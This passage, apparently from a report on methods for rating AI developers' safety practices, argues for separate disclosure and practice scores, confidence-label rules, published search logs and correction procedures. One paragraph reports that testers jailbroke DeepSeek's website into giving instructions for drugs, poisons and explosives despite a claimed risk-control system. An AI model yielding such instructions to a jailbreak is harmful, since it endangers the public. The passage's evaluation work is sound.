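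| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | No credit | Unknown | None |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No credit | Unknown | None |

Using two scores also avoids penalizing a company twice for publishing little. FLI already has an Information Sharing domain, so such a company loses points there and again wherever a missing document counts as missing practice. If disclosure were scored only once, the overall grade would depend less on it.

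Some evidence would raise a developer's disclosure score and lower its practice score. DeepSeek deserves disclosure credit for publishing its high jailbreak rate. It says a "risk control system" solves the problem, but when staff of the China Media Project tried a jailbreak on DeepSeek's website, where this system was presumably running, they still got instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives, according to Lingua Sinica. That result belongs in the practice score. A single grade would mix the company's candour with the weakness it admitted.

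The confidence label should also follow a rule, or raters will tend to write "medium" for everything. One simple rule is to rate confidence as high if the bounds for a whole domain are less than 0.5 points apart, medium if they are up to 1.5 points apart and low beyond that. The bounds in the example are 2.67 points apart, so it gets "low". The cutoffs are a matter of choice, but readers can recalculate the label themselves. A second label could mark grades based only on the company's own statements.

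The drawback of giving two scores is that readers may ignore one or add them together. A journalist who needs a single figure will probably use the ranking, so the rater should decide which score determines it and say so in the table's title. For most current rankings, "How much companies disclose about safety" would be a more accurate title than "How safe companies are".

### Publishing the search and correcting the result

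SemiAnalysis limited its finding to three defined types of document, so readers can see that it may have missed others, such as WeChat posts or stock-exchange filings. An index should go further and publish the search log for every entry it codes "Not found". DeepSeek could then quickly see that the rater had not opened its paper on sandboxes, and other researchers could continue the search without repeating it.

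A log should also record failures, such as a page that would not load or a term that returned thousands of irrelevant results. Raters may not want to publish these because they make the work look incomplete. But leaving them out gives readers too much confidence in the search, and readers who see the failures might know another way to find the information.

New evidence will keep arriving after publication, so the rater needs a rule for corrections. The delays in SemiAnalysis's study suggest checking again six weeks and one year after a model's release. The first check would catch about half of the late results, and the second would catch nearly all of them.

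Each correction should give the old entry, the new one, the date and the source. The rater should recalculate the score at once instead of waiting for the next edition. The old version should stay online, since news stories will keep citing it.

Corrections also help estimate how good the search was. Suppose an index publishes 40 "Not found" entries for Chinese companies and 40 for American and European ones. If readers and companies later correct ten of the Chinese entries and only two of the others, the search was probably weaker in Chinese, and the remaining 30 Chinese entries deserve less confidence. The rater could lower the labels on those entries before the next edition and spend more of its search time on Chinese sources.
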